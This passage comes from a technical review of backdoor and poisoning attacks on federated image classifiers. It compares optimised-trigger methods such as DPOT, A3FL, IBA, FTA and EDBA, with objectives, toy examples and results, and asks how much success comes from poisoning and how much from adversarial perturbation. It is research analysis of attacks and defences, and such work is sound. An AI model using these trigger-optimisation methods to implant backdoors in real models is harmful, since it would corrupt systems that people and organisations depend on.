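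Sentinel is also presented as a defence against data poisoning, but that can only be partly true. The system makes the dataset read-only before training begins, which prevents an attacker from swapping the data afterwards. If a marked car is already labelled "bird" when the program loads it, training on it will still pass every check Sentinel makes. Similarly, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protected hardware, explains that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

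The hardware is also less secure when the attacker owns the machine. Sentinel's threat model leaves out most physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets from protected memory through a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Guards at a data centre make these attacks harder for outsiders, but in federated learning the malicious participant may be the organisation that runs the data centre. If it could extract the key that signs the reports, it could forge reports of training that never took place. Phones don't have removable memory modules, so these two attacks are a greater concern when the participants are hospitals or banks than when they are phone owners.

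### How realistic is each level?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked at Google, estimated how many participants an attacker could realistically control. They based their figures on surveys and conversations with experts. For systems that train on phones, they considered it plausible for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so these limits would still mean a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning.

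The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, but 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

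By this standard, the eight malicious participants in the word-prediction experiment were just about realistic, at 0.01% of the total. Data poisoning needed 0.5% or 2.5%, which is five or 25 times the plausible maximum for that attack. Data poisoning was therefore the less practical attack, although it usually seems more practical because it requires less access. This comparison holds only for that experiment, in which the server did not limit the size of updates. The plausible maximums are also rough estimates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues used them to study attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors.

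Data-only attackers can also gain influence by supplying more data. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume they can supply up to 100 times as much as an average participant has. If the server weights updates by the number of examples, and nine honest participants have 500 each, a malicious one with 50,000 would have about 92% of the weight in the average. The researchers found that capping the size of each participant's dataset was highly effective against the data poisoning attacks they studied.

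They consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk when the participants are organisations, because the participants have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. This argument applies better to outside hackers than to a dishonest member or employee, who may have legitimate control over the training computers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also reject the combination that Zhang, Gong and Reiter later assumed, in which the attacker can read the global model but can change only the data. They argue that an attacker has to break into a device to see the model, and would then change the update because that attack is stronger. With protected hardware, breaking into the rest of the device would no longer be enough to change the update. The attacker would still need a way to see the model in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that phones keep this model separate from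 the one that makes predictions, so access to the prediction model reveals nothing about it. If the protected environment also kept the model in training secret, an attacker who could change only the data would have to choose a trigger without seeing the model it is meant to fool.

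## How a trigger is optimised from local data

An attacker who cannot see the global model has to choose a fixed trigger in advance and rely on poisoned examples to teach the model to associate it with the target label. A malicious participant who receives the global model can instead compute a trigger from that model and their own examples. This optimised trigger pushes the model towards the target label even before any poisoned training, so the model has less to learn.

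### Fixed triggers

Most experiments use a small square of pixels. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues used a square of 5 by 5 pixels, which covers about 2.4% of a picture.

A fixed trigger can also be an object. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, trained a model to sort photos of celebrities by hair colour, with ten participants, two of them malicious. An image-editing model added masks or sunglasses to photos of people with one hair colour, and the malicious participants labelled these photos with another. The experimenters then varied the colour of the trigger and kept everything else the same. These were the attack success rates:

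| Trigger | Hair colour → false label | Black trigger | White trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → "blond" | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Mask | Blond → "black" | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | Black → "blond" | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | Blond → "black" | 96.6% | 93.0% |

In all four comparisons, the trigger closer to the target hair colour worked better, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. At least one of these gaps is unreliable, because the black mask's 84.7% has a standard deviation of 11.1 points, which is more than its distance from the white mask's result. The pattern still makes sense, because a model that sorts hair colours probably treats pale areas around a face as a sign of blond hair, so a white mask makes it more likely to predict blond.

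Learning to tell cars from birds gives the model no reason to connect a square in the corner of an image with birds, so the poisoned examples alone have to teach it that association. Averaging the participants' updates then weakens the association.

Object triggers are also hard to improve systematically. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses on faces and a small blue cap symbol above stop signs. They point out that an attacker makes such triggers by editing photos, so the attacker cannot calculate how a slightly different shape or position would affect the model. The attacker can only try items from a list of possible edits. Pixel values are numbers, however, and an attacker can adjust them with the same method that training uses to adjust weights.

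### The trigger objective

Ordinary training keeps the examples fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. Trigger optimisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, express the basic version as a search for the trigger T that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ ℓ(Gₜ; T(x), y\*)

As before, Gₜ is the current global model, T(x) is a picture with the trigger added and y\* is the target label. The sum runs over N of the participant's own pictures. The best trigger makes Gₜ most confident in y\*, averaged over those pictures.

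The formula uses neither data from the honest participants nor the true labels of the pictures, so an attacker could use unlabelled pictures for this step. The attacker then uses the optimised trigger for ordinary dirty-label poisoning. If the server selects the attacker again, they can repeat the search on the new global model.

To illustrate what the search looks for, suppose a toy model classifies pictures with four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies the four values by the weights 0.1, −0.8, 0.05 and 0.6 and adds the results. If the total, called the margin, is above zero, the model chooses "bird"; otherwise it chooses "car". With all four pixels at 0.5, the margin is −0.025, so the model narrowly chooses "car".

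The attacker may change two pixels. The second and fourth have the most influence because their weights are furthest from zero. Turning the second pixel black raises the margin by 0.4, and turning the fourth white raises it by 0.3. Together these changes add 0.7 and bring the margin to 0.675. Turning the first and third pixels white instead would add only 0.075 and bring the margin to 0.05.

Both triggers change the answer to "bird", but the weaker one only just does. If other parts of a larger picture lowered the margin by a further 0.3, only the stronger trigger would still work. A trigger's pixel values matter as well as its position. A white patch over the two most influential pixels would lower the margin by 0.1, because the second pixel has to be dark.

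In a neural network, a pixel's influence depends on the rest of the picture, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. The attacker instead computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each pixel. They then move the trigger's pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat both steps many times. The same trigger has to work on all the attacker's pictures, and a change that helps with a red car on a road may do nothing for a white ship at sea.

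### Choosing the position as well as the values

Many optimised attacks fix the trigger's position and shape and adjust only its pixel values. In DPOT ("data poisoning with optimized trigger"), Zhang, Gong and Reiter choose the position as well as the pixel values. They assume that protected hardware prevents any tampering with training.

DPOT first pools the pictures of all the malicious participants. For every pixel position, the attacker computes the gradient on each picture, sums the gradients and takes the absolute value of the sum. The positions with the largest values become the trigger. Because the attacker sums before taking the absolute value, the gradients largely cancel out at positions where some pictures need a brighter pixel and others need a darker one. This favours positions where most pictures need a change in the same direction. These positions need not be next to each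 other, so the trigger can be a set of scattered dots.

The attacker then sets each chosen pixel to its average value across the pictures and improves these values step by step, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The attacker repeats the whole calculation from scratch in every round.

Optimising the trigger reduces how much the poisoned examples change the weights, because if the trigger already makes the global model choose the target label, the loss on those examples is small from the start. The resulting update should look much like an honest one. Zhang, Gong and Reiter prove a result of this kind for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In a neural network, a trigger of 25 pixels reduces the loss on the poisoned examples but does not remove it.

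DPOT was tested on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, two of them malicious, and all 50 took part in every round. When the server simply averaged the updates, DPOT's optimised trigger and a fixed trigger of the same size both reached a final attack success rate of 100%. The optimised trigger got there sooner, and its success rate averaged over all rounds was 98.5%, compared with 88% for the fixed one. The gap was wider with a nine-pixel trigger, where the averages were 95% and 60%, although the fixed trigger still ended at 94%. With plain averaging and enough rounds, optimisation mostly lets the attacker succeed sooner and with fewer pixels.

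### Training the trigger to survive unlearning

The basic objective fits the trigger to the current global model, but that model will change as soon as the server combines the next updates, and the attacker cannot predict how. In A3FL, Zhang, Jia and colleagues instead make the pessimistic assumption that someone knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

The attacker simulates this on a copy of the global model, written G′ₜ. The attack therefore has two levels. At the upper level, the attacker looks for the trigger T that minimises the loss on both models:

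(1/N) × Σ [ ℓ(Gₜ; T(x), y\*) + λ × ℓ(G′ₜ; T(x), y\*) ]

At the lower level, the copy starts from Gₜ and learns to give the same triggered pictures their true labels, y, by minimising:

(1/N) × Σ ℓ(G′ₜ; T(x), y)

The attacker alternates between the levels, improving the trigger for a few steps and then training the copy to unlearn it a little. λ (lambda) sets how much the copy counts. λ shrinks as the copy drifts away from the global model, because the attacker could not make the trigger work on a copy that had completely unlearned it.

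In the toy model, suppose the attacker may change only one pixel. Under the basic objective, the second pixel is the better choice because it adds 0.4 to the margin, while the fourth adds 0.3. Now suppose the model can easily unlearn its dependence on the second pixel, so that pixel's weight shrinks to −0.1, but needs the fourth to recognise ordinary birds. After unlearning, the second pixel adds only 0.05, while the fourth still adds 0.3. If the models before and after unlearning count equally, the fourth pixel becomes the better choice, because it adds 0.6 in total and the second adds 0.45. Simulating unlearning therefore steers the attacker towards features that the model cannot unlearn without harming its main task.

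Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared A3FL with four other attacks. Two used fixed triggers, and the other two, F3BA and CerP, optimised them, as A3FL does. As the paper describes them, F3BA chooses a trigger to make the network's internal values for a triggered picture as different as possible from those for the clean version, and also flips the signs of some weights. CerP adjusts the trigger and the local model together, with a penalty that keeps the local weights close to the global ones.

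The most striking result was on CIFAR-10, where one of 100 participants was malicious and the server limited the size of updates. A3FL had an attack success rate of 99.75%, while none of the other four attacks exceeded 13.9%. Even a rate of 13.9% may mean the attack had almost no effect, because the paper appears to count pictures already of the target class, which make up 10% of the total. The other attacks reached similar rates to A3FL only when many more participants were malicious.

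The simulated unlearning does not explain this lead. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried several weights for the second term, including zero, which switches it off. Under the same limit on updates, the highest and lowest success rates differed by only half a percentage point, so the attack worked about as well with the plain objective. F3BA and CerP more likely did poorly because they keep the malicious participant's model weights so close to the global model that the backdoor is weak, a reason the paper also gives.

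The second term made more difference after the attack ended. In a test with 20 malicious participants and plain averaging, the success rate at the end of the attack was 100% with or without the term. After another 1,000 rounds of honest training, the rate was 84.65% with the term and 69.01% without it.

### A different faint trigger for each picture

DPOT and A3FL put the same visible pattern on every picture. A generator is a second neural network that takes a picture and produces a trigger for that picture alone. The attacker adds its output, g(x), to the original:

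T(x) = x + g(x)

The attacker optimises the generator's weights instead of a set of pixel values, using the same loss that pushes predictions towards the target label. Limiting the size of g(x) keeps the change faint.

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), short for "irreversible backdoor attack", limits how much the trigger can change each pixel. This spreads the trigger over the whole picture, whereas a limit on the total change could leave a visible mark in one place. The limit starts at 0.3 and gradually tightens to 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A tight limit from the start would make the trigger generator hard to train, because the global model it has to fool keeps changing.

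The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious participant trains only the generator and sends the server honest updates. The second begins once the generator fools the participant's own model often enough. The participant then trains that model on triggered pictures with the target label and sends poisoned updates. It also retrains the generator from time to time to keep up with the global model.

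When a single malicious participant joined every tenth round, the attack's success rate was 87.13% on CIFAR-10 and 99.07% on handwritten digits. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.22 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker thoroughly understands the server and its defences, which is a stronger assumption than in most other papers. Dao and colleagues object that training the generator until it reaches a set success rate could take so long that the participant misses the server's deadline.

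In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) also use a generator, but they limit the size of the whole change to a picture, calculated in the same way as the size of an update. The limit was 2 on CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each number by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. They train the generator with the model fixed, then train the model with the generator fixed. Training became unstable when they alternated between the two.

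Qiao and colleagues explain the advantage of such triggers by how the network processes a picture. Its early layers turn the picture into a list of internal features, and its last layers connect these features to a label. A corner square produces features of its own, so poisoned training has to build a new connection from them to "bird", which requires conspicuous changes to the weights. A generator can instead alter a picture of a car so that its features resemble those of a real bird, which the network already connects to "bird".

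As evidence, they plotted the internal features of 1,000 ordinary pictures and 100 triggered ones. The triggered pictures formed a separate group when the trigger was a square patch, but overlapped with the target class when FTA's triggers were used. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it. The researchers also found that FTA's updates were closer to honest updates than a standard patch attack's were.

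Under plain averaging, FTA's success rate averaged above 97% over four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly 83% after 50 rounds, about 60 percentage points above the average of the other attacks. But the success rate dropped towards zero on several datasets as the researchers made the trigger fainter by tightening the limit on added noise. On black-and-white pictures, people could still easily see the noise at the limits the attack needed.

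When a generator makes a separate trigger for each image, the attacker needs access to the digital file before the model receives it. Physical triggers, such as sunglasses or a sticker on a car, do not require this access.

### Separating the backdoor from the main task

All the objectives so far, apart from F3BA's, push the model directly towards the target label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that such a trigger may only nudge pictures across the boundary between two classes, where later honest updates can easily undo the effect. Their method, EDBA, looks for a trigger that makes the model's output for a triggered picture as different as possible from its output for the clean one:

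maximise Σ d( f(T(x)), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the list of scores the model gives to the classes, and d measures how much two such lists differ in direction. The target label is not used until the next step, when the malicious participant trains its model to connect the trigger with that label while keeping the model close to the global one. The paper calls the method a min-max attack because the trigger search maximises a difference and the training step then minimises a loss.

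EDBA and FTA rest on ideas that seem opposite but are partly compatible. With EDBA, Wang, Wang and colleagues want to keep the backdoor separate from the main task, while with FTA, Qiao and colleagues want triggered pictures to reuse what the model has learned for that task. A model can give very different outputs for the same car with and without the trigger, yet still represent the triggered car internally as similar to a bird. Because both attacks work well, it is harder to say which explanation is right.

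EDBA reached a success rate of 95.71% on CIFAR-10 with uneven data when one of 200 participants was malicious and joined every tenth round. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues with no defence and with six different defences, A3FL scored between 99.95% and 100%, and EDBA between 99.75% and 100%. The two attacks performed about equally, so these results do not support the researchers' claim that A3FL is less consistent and easily weakened by defences. EDBA's search for a trigger also adds computing time.

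### Does a local trigger work on the global model?

Zhang, Jia and colleagues designed A3FL to address the problem that a trigger that works on the malicious participant's model may stop working after the server combines all the updates. Zhang, Gong and Reiter say they did not find this problem.

Evidence for the problem comes from attack success rates measured before and after aggregation. With five malicious participants out of 100, every attack that Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested succeeded about 100% of the time on the participant's own trained model. On the global model, F3BA started below 20% and took longer than A3FL to reach 100%. With a single malicious participant, CerP also reached 100% locally but stayed low globally.

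Zhang, Gong and Reiter reply that this does not match their results. They computed DPOT's trigger from the current global model alone, and it had an average success rate of 98.5% on the next global model. They add that nobody has shown that a copy that has unlearned the trigger is closer to the next global model than the current model is.

The two groups measured different things. A rate of 100% on the malicious participant's own model is unsurprising, because that model has already trained on the trigger. Some of the later drop comes from averaging, which dilutes the update whatever the trigger looks like, and the fixed-trigger attacks showed a drop too. Testing the trigger by itself requires computing it from one global model and trying it on the next, without any poisoned training in between.

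Zhang, Gong and Reiter ran this test. Under plain averaging, the average success rate without poisoning was 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. With poisoning, it was 98.5% and 92.9%. A trigger computed from local data therefore does transfer, but only partly, and the poisoned training supplies the rest. (That it works at all on an unpoisoned model raises the question of whether it is a backdoor.)

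Their set-up also made transfer easier. Every participant joined every round, so the attacker could compute a new trigger each time, and that trigger had to work only on the next global model. In the A3FL experiments, the server selected ten of 100 participants per round, so a lone malicious participant would wait about ten rounds on average between selections, while the global model moved further from the version it had last seen. The local trigger may well have failed more often in that setting.

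### Impossible pixel values

Dao and colleagues found an error in A3FL's published code that casts doubt on some of its results. A real picture cannot contain a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The code limited the values in triggered pictures to between −2 and 2, but Dao and colleagues say the correct range is 0 to 1. Some common ways of rescaling pictures produce negative values, so how serious the error is depends on how the code prepares its pictures.

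In the toy model, such an error would make a large difference. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the best two-pixel trigger adds 0.7 to the margin. If the second pixel could go down to −2 and the fourth up to 2, the trigger would add 2.9, but no camera or image file could produce that trigger.

Dao and colleagues write that the attack became significantly less effective once they fixed the error, but they give no before-and-after figures. They also found that most attack code adds the trigger after the program has rescaled the picture, whereas a real attacker would have to add it to the original picture.

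A3FL still did well on CIFAR-10 in their benchmark, which presumably uses the corrected code. With 10% of the participants malicious and plain averaging, its success rate was 96.9%, compared with 58.2% for a fixed patch. On FEMNIST, the fixed patch did better, with 65.2% compared with 60.1% for A3FL. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grey pictures leave too little room for optimisation. The trigger sizes support this, since a 5 by 5 colour patch gives the attacker 75 numbers to adjust, while the 4 by 4 grey patch on FEMNIST gives only 16. IBA, which can change every pixel, reached 97.6% on FEMNIST.

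### One attack in four tests

A3FL appears in four of these studies, each of which also tested a fixed patch on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Malicious participants | A3FL | Fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 1 of 100, starting at round 1,900, with limited updates | 99.75% | At most 13.9% |
| Zhang, Gong and Reiter | 2 of 50, starting at round 1 | 48.9% | 100% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100, starting after round 2,000 | 96.9% | 58.2% |
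| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Apparently 50 of 200 | 100% | 9.43% |

The results for the fixed patch vary even more than those for A3FL. The 9.43% in the last row is no better than chance, yet the same kind of attack succeeded elsewhere with far fewer malicious participants. Any optimised trigger can look good when compared with such a weak baseline.

Zhang, Gong and Reiter's result for A3FL is the outlier in the other direction. They kept only the poisoned data from the rival attacks and attacked from the first round, when the global model was still changing quickly. They suggest that a trigger that changes from round to round can be harder for the model to learn than a fixed one, unless the optimisation is thorough. DPOT, whose trigger also changes every round, reached 100% under the same conditions.

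The researchers also had a stake in the rankings. The A3FL and DPOT papers each found their own attack to be the strongest, and Wang, Wang and colleagues described theirs as the most consistent even though A3FL matched it. Dao and colleagues proposed no new attack, but three of the four had worked on IBA, which beat A3FL in their benchmark. Several groups found that optimised triggers outperform fixed ones on colour pictures, but the order among the optimised attacks depends largely on who ran the test.

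## Backdoor or adversarial perturbation

DPOT's trigger worked on about half of the CIFAR-10 test images even when nobody poisoned the training data. A model trained on clean data could not have learned a backdoor, so the trigger must have worked for another reason.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for people to notice, that makes an ordinary model misclassify it. The attacker looks for a change that moves the input across the boundary between two classes, without interfering with training. Most perturbations are made for a single picture, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one pattern can work on most pictures.

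### One pattern for most pictures

Let k(x) be the label that a model gives to picture x. A pattern v is a universal adversarial perturbation if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the pattern's size to ξ (xi), which keeps the pattern faint. The second requires the pattern to change the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of all pictures. If δ (delta) is 0.2, for example, it must change the labels of at least 80% of the pictures.

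To find such a pattern, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went one at a time through 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a picture's class, they calculated the smallest extra change that would do so and added it to the pattern. They then reduced the result if it changed any pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 255. On six networks, the pattern changed the networks' labels for 78% to 94% of new pictures.

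The search does not need much data. A pattern found using only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed the labels one network predicted for more than 30% of new pictures. If 100 participants split the CIFAR-10 training set, each has 500 pictures on average.

These patterns only had to change the label, and most pictures ended up in a few classes that the researchers had not chosen. A backdoor attacker has the harder task of getting one particular label. But when the same trigger goes on every picture, the basic trigger objective in the last section is a search for a universal perturbation with a chosen target. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) makes the same connection, describing changes to the input and changes to the model as two routes to the same misclassification, and a backdoor attack uses both.

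### Success before any poisoning

On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured attack success rates of up to 60% before the attacker had begun to poison the model. They mention this in a remark on optimised triggers in general, without naming the attack that reached 60%, and conclude that the triggers were acting as universal adversarial perturbations. (Strictly, the word "universal" does not fit IBA, which makes a different trigger for each picture, but the same doubt applies to it.)

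This suggests that poisoning deserves credit for only part of a reported success rate. The argument has four steps:

1. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns in training, so a success counts as implanted only if poisoned training caused it.
2. The attack success rate counts every triggered picture that the model assigns to the target label, whatever the cause.
3. An optimised trigger can produce the target label on a model that nobody has poisoned.
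4. Some of the pictures in a reported success rate would therefore have counted without any poisoning.

The second step follows from how the rate works, and several experiments support the third. Somebody could reject the first and define a backdoor as any hidden pattern that reliably controls a model, wherever it came from. That definition has some appeal for a defender who has only the finished model. *Universal Soldier* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that on larger datasets the natural features of a class can be strong enough to yield perturbations about as small as a real trigger. In that case, a pattern's size would not reveal whether anybody had implanted it.

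However, the origin matters for choosing a defence. A server that blocked every malicious update would prevent an implanted backdoor, but not a perturbation that works on an honestly trained model. A participant can find such a perturbation using only the global model, which it receives anyway, and still return an honest update.

The 60% figure cannot make the word "some" in the fourth step more precise, because it describes the model before the attack. Both the model and the trigger changed over the attack's 300 rounds, so subtracting 60% from the final rate would compare different triggers on models at different stages of training.

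### Comparing with an unpoisoned model

A fairer comparison uses a matched unpoisoned model. It starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of rounds with the same participants, but the malicious ones train honestly. The experimenter then tests one trigger on both models:

Added success = success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the matched unpoisoned model

Suppose the attacker puts an optimised trigger on 200 test pictures of cars, and an experimenter repeats the test with a fixed square. The results might look like this:

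| Trigger | Classified as birds by the unpoisoned model | Classified as birds by the poisoned model | Added success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 110 (55%) | 190 (95%) | 40 points |
| Fixed square | 2 (1%) | 180 (90%) | 89 points |

Poisoning accounts for only 80 of the optimised trigger's 190 successes, compared with 178 of the square trigger's 180, even though the optimised trigger scores five points higher by the usual measure.

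In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a test very close to this one, using centralised training. They trained two clean models on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, then used one to compute faint triggers for individual pictures and the other to test them. They also tested a fixed patch for comparison. They then poisoned 1% of the training set with each kind of trigger and trained new models.

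On the poisoned models, the two kinds of trigger had nearly equal success rates, 99.91% for the optimised triggers and 99.87% for the patch. On the clean model, the optimised triggers already succeeded 74.82% of the time, but the patch only 0.52%. Poisoning therefore added about 25 percentage points to the success rate of the optimised triggers and 99 to that of the patch.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues computed the triggers with four different networks. Success on the clean model ranged from 41% to 76%, and poisoning added 34 points on average. So how much poisoning adds depends partly on how well the attacker's model matches the target. In federated learning the match is close, because the participant has the global model.

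If a trigger already works on 74.82% of pictures without poisoning, poisoning can raise the success rate by at most 25.18 percentage points. In the first test, the increase was 25.09 points. This increase does not show how strongly the model learned the trigger. To test that, an experimenter could make the trigger fainter until the unpoisoned model no longer responded to it, then check whether the poisoned model still did.

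Zhang, Gong and Reiter's tests of DPOT on CIFAR-10 are the closest federated equivalent. Under plain averaging, the final success rate was 55.6% without poisoning and 100% with it, a difference of 44.4 points. When the server used a defence called FLAIR, the rates were 54.1% and 62.3%, so poisoning added only 8.2 points. This suggests that FLAIR blocked most of what poisoning could add and that the trigger alone accounted for most of the remaining success. Without the comparison, the 62.3% success rate would suggest that the defence had failed.

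The attacker in these experiments recomputed the trigger in each run, so the poisoned and unpoisoned models faced different triggers. The comparison therefore measures how much an attacker gains by poisoning instead of just searching for the best perturbation. This may be a better way to judge the threat than testing a single trigger on both models, which can exaggerate the effect of poisoning if the attacker tailored that trigger to the poisoned model.

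### Hiding the update while teaching the model

DPOT hides the malicious update by using a trigger that already works before poisoning, so training on it barely changes the weights, which also means the model learns very little from it.

Under the usual classification loss, this trade-off depends on the probability p that the model gives the target label. The example pushes up the model's score for that label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. This factor falls from 0.99 when p is 1% to 0.01 when p is 99%, which makes the example about a hundred times less conspicuous by this measure but also gives it about a hundred times less effect on the model.

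Zhang, Gong and Reiter prove their concealment result for linear regression, in which the model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The proposition is that a trigger chosen to minimise the current model's error on the poisoned examples also keeps the poisoned update close to a clean one. The gradient shows why. With the squared error as the loss, a poisoned example changes the weights in proportion to:

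2 × (w · T(x) − y\*) × T(x)

Here w · T(x) is the model's output for the triggered input, and y\* is the output the attacker wants. If y\* is 1 and the model already gives 0.9, the bracket is −0.1. If the trigger failed and the output were 0, the bracket would be −1, and the weight update would be roughly ten times as large. If the output were 1, the example would not change the weights.

The proposition supports the claim that a better trigger makes the update harder to notice, but it does not establish that the update implants a backdoor. In the extreme case where the error on every poisoned example is zero, those examples do not change the weights, and any success comes from the perturbation alone.

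A single trigger will rarely reach that extreme. In a linear model, a fixed patch contributes the same amount to the output for every picture. It can bring the average output to the target, but the differences between pictures remain and cause some error. The proposition does not cover neural networks, which are more complicated.

Before poisoning, DPOT's trigger fails on nearly half the pictures, so the model can still learn from them. These pictures have a high loss, so they do most to change the model, but they also do most to make the update differ from an honest one. Small changes could still add up over many rounds, especially as honest participants have no triggered pictures with correct labels to counteract them. Under plain averaging, which doesn't penalise unusual updates, poisoning raised DPOT's success rate to 100%. Under FLAIR, where concealment matters, it added little. This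 fits the trade-off between changing the model and concealing the update, although other defences may behave differently.

### What poisoning can still add

Poisoning can turn a partly successful trigger into a nearly perfect one. Testing this requires comparing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, as both Huang and colleagues and Zhang, Gong and Reiter did. The difference between 55.6% and 100% could be decisive for an attacker, for example one who has only one chance to get a picture past the model. The FLAIR result shows that this benefit can shrink when the server uses a defense.

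Poisoning might also keep a trigger working as the model changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues doubt that a trigger resembling an adversarial perturbation can last, and their own method, EDBA, searches for a trigger without using the target label. On an unpoisoned model, EDBA's trigger should change many predicted labels, but not particularly to the attacker's target. More of EDBA's success therefore probably comes from the implanted backdoor, at least in the first round of the attack. Later triggers are harder to judge, because the attacker computes them from a global model that may already contain the backdoor.

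An experimenter would test whether poisoning makes a trigger last by freezing the trigger when the attack ends, continuing honest training on both the poisoned and the matched unpoisoned model, and comparing how fast the trigger's success rate falls in each. The curves Zhang, Jia and colleagues published for A3FL cover only poisoned models. They show that A3FL outlasts other attacks, but not how long its trigger would have worked without poisoning.

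It might have worked for quite a while. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each of their patterns on five networks for which they had not designed it, and it still changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. If a perturbation can carry over to a different network, it could plausibly survive a few hundred more rounds of training on the same one. A3FL even selects for this by choosing triggers that resist simulated unlearning. (The 39% to 74% counts any change of label, so the rate for one chosen label would be lower.)

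An attacker who can compute new triggers may not need a lasting backdoor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make a network more robust by training it for five more passes on a mix of clean and perturbed pictures. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of the network's predicted labels, down from 93.7% before the extra training.

A third possible benefit is a smaller or fainter trigger. Pang and colleagues provide good evidence for this in centralised training, where the attacker adjusted the input and the model together. In one experiment on pictures of skin lesions, they measured the model's average confidence in the false label. Perturbation alone, limited to a fifth of the input change that a pure perturbation attack needed, produced about 25% confidence. Poisoning alone, limited to a fifth of the side effects that a pure poisoning attack had on other pictures, produced about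 40%. Combining the two at these levels raised confidence above 80%. This experiment altered pictures individually, but they also report that the combination allows smaller and more transparent backdoor triggers.

In federated learning, the evidence is less direct. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested A3FL with triggers from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 pixels while the server limited the size of updates, and all the success rates were within 1.75 percentage points of one another. The smallest trigger covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and a perturbation that small seems unlikely to do so well without a backdoor. Confirming this would require testing each trigger size on an unpoisoned model.

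### When the attacker has to edit the picture anyway

Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2018, when they called pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial perturbations. The attacker has to poison the model during training and then edit the picture when the model is in use. An attacker who can edit the picture could apply an adversarial perturbation instead, without poisoning the model.

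This argument is most convincing when the attacker has a recent copy of the model and time to compute a perturbation for each picture. It is less convincing for a fixed pattern, since the patch that Huang and colleagues tested almost never worked without poisoning but worked almost every time with it. Poisoning lets the attacker choose a simple mark in advance and apply it later without access to the model.

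Semantic backdoors avoid the objection because nobody has to edit the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to recognise a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An attacker using adversarial perturbations would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor uses the unaltered advertisement as its trigger and works in every car that uses the model. There is no particular reason to expect an unpoisoned model to confuse the advertisement with a stop sign, so nearly all of the attack's success would come from poisoning.

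## Attackers without extra data or access to the server

To implant a backdoor, an attacker needs examples to train on and an update that still works after aggregation. Researchers often assume that the attacker has only the malicious participant's own data and no access to the server. Each limit can mean several things, and each makes the attack harder in a different way.

### What is missing and what remains

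Having no auxiliary data could mean any of three things. Suppose the malicious participant in the running example holds 500 of the 50,000 training pictures. The attacker could be unable to get any more pictures of the ten classes. The limit could instead be only that the attacker can't see the other participants' data, and so doesn't know how many of them have cars or whether any of those cars carry the mark. Or the attacker could lack a whole class, for example by having no pictures of birds when the goal is to get marked cars classified as birds.

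An attacker without access to the server cannot change how it combines updates. The attacker may also not know the aggregation rule, whether the server uses a defence, which rounds they will join, or what the honest participants send. Knowing one of these does not reveal the others, since a company might publish its aggregation rule while secure aggregation hides every honest update.

The attacker still has the malicious participant's own examples and receives the global model each time the server selects that participant. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker also knows the learning rate and number of training steps that honest participants use, since the malicious participant is supposed to use them too.

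Papers use contradictory terms for this position. Wen and colleagues call it "white-box" because the attacker can read the model. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls its setting "strict black-box", meaning that the defences and the other participants' updates are hidden from the attacker, who still receives the global model and retrains copies of it.

### Too few examples

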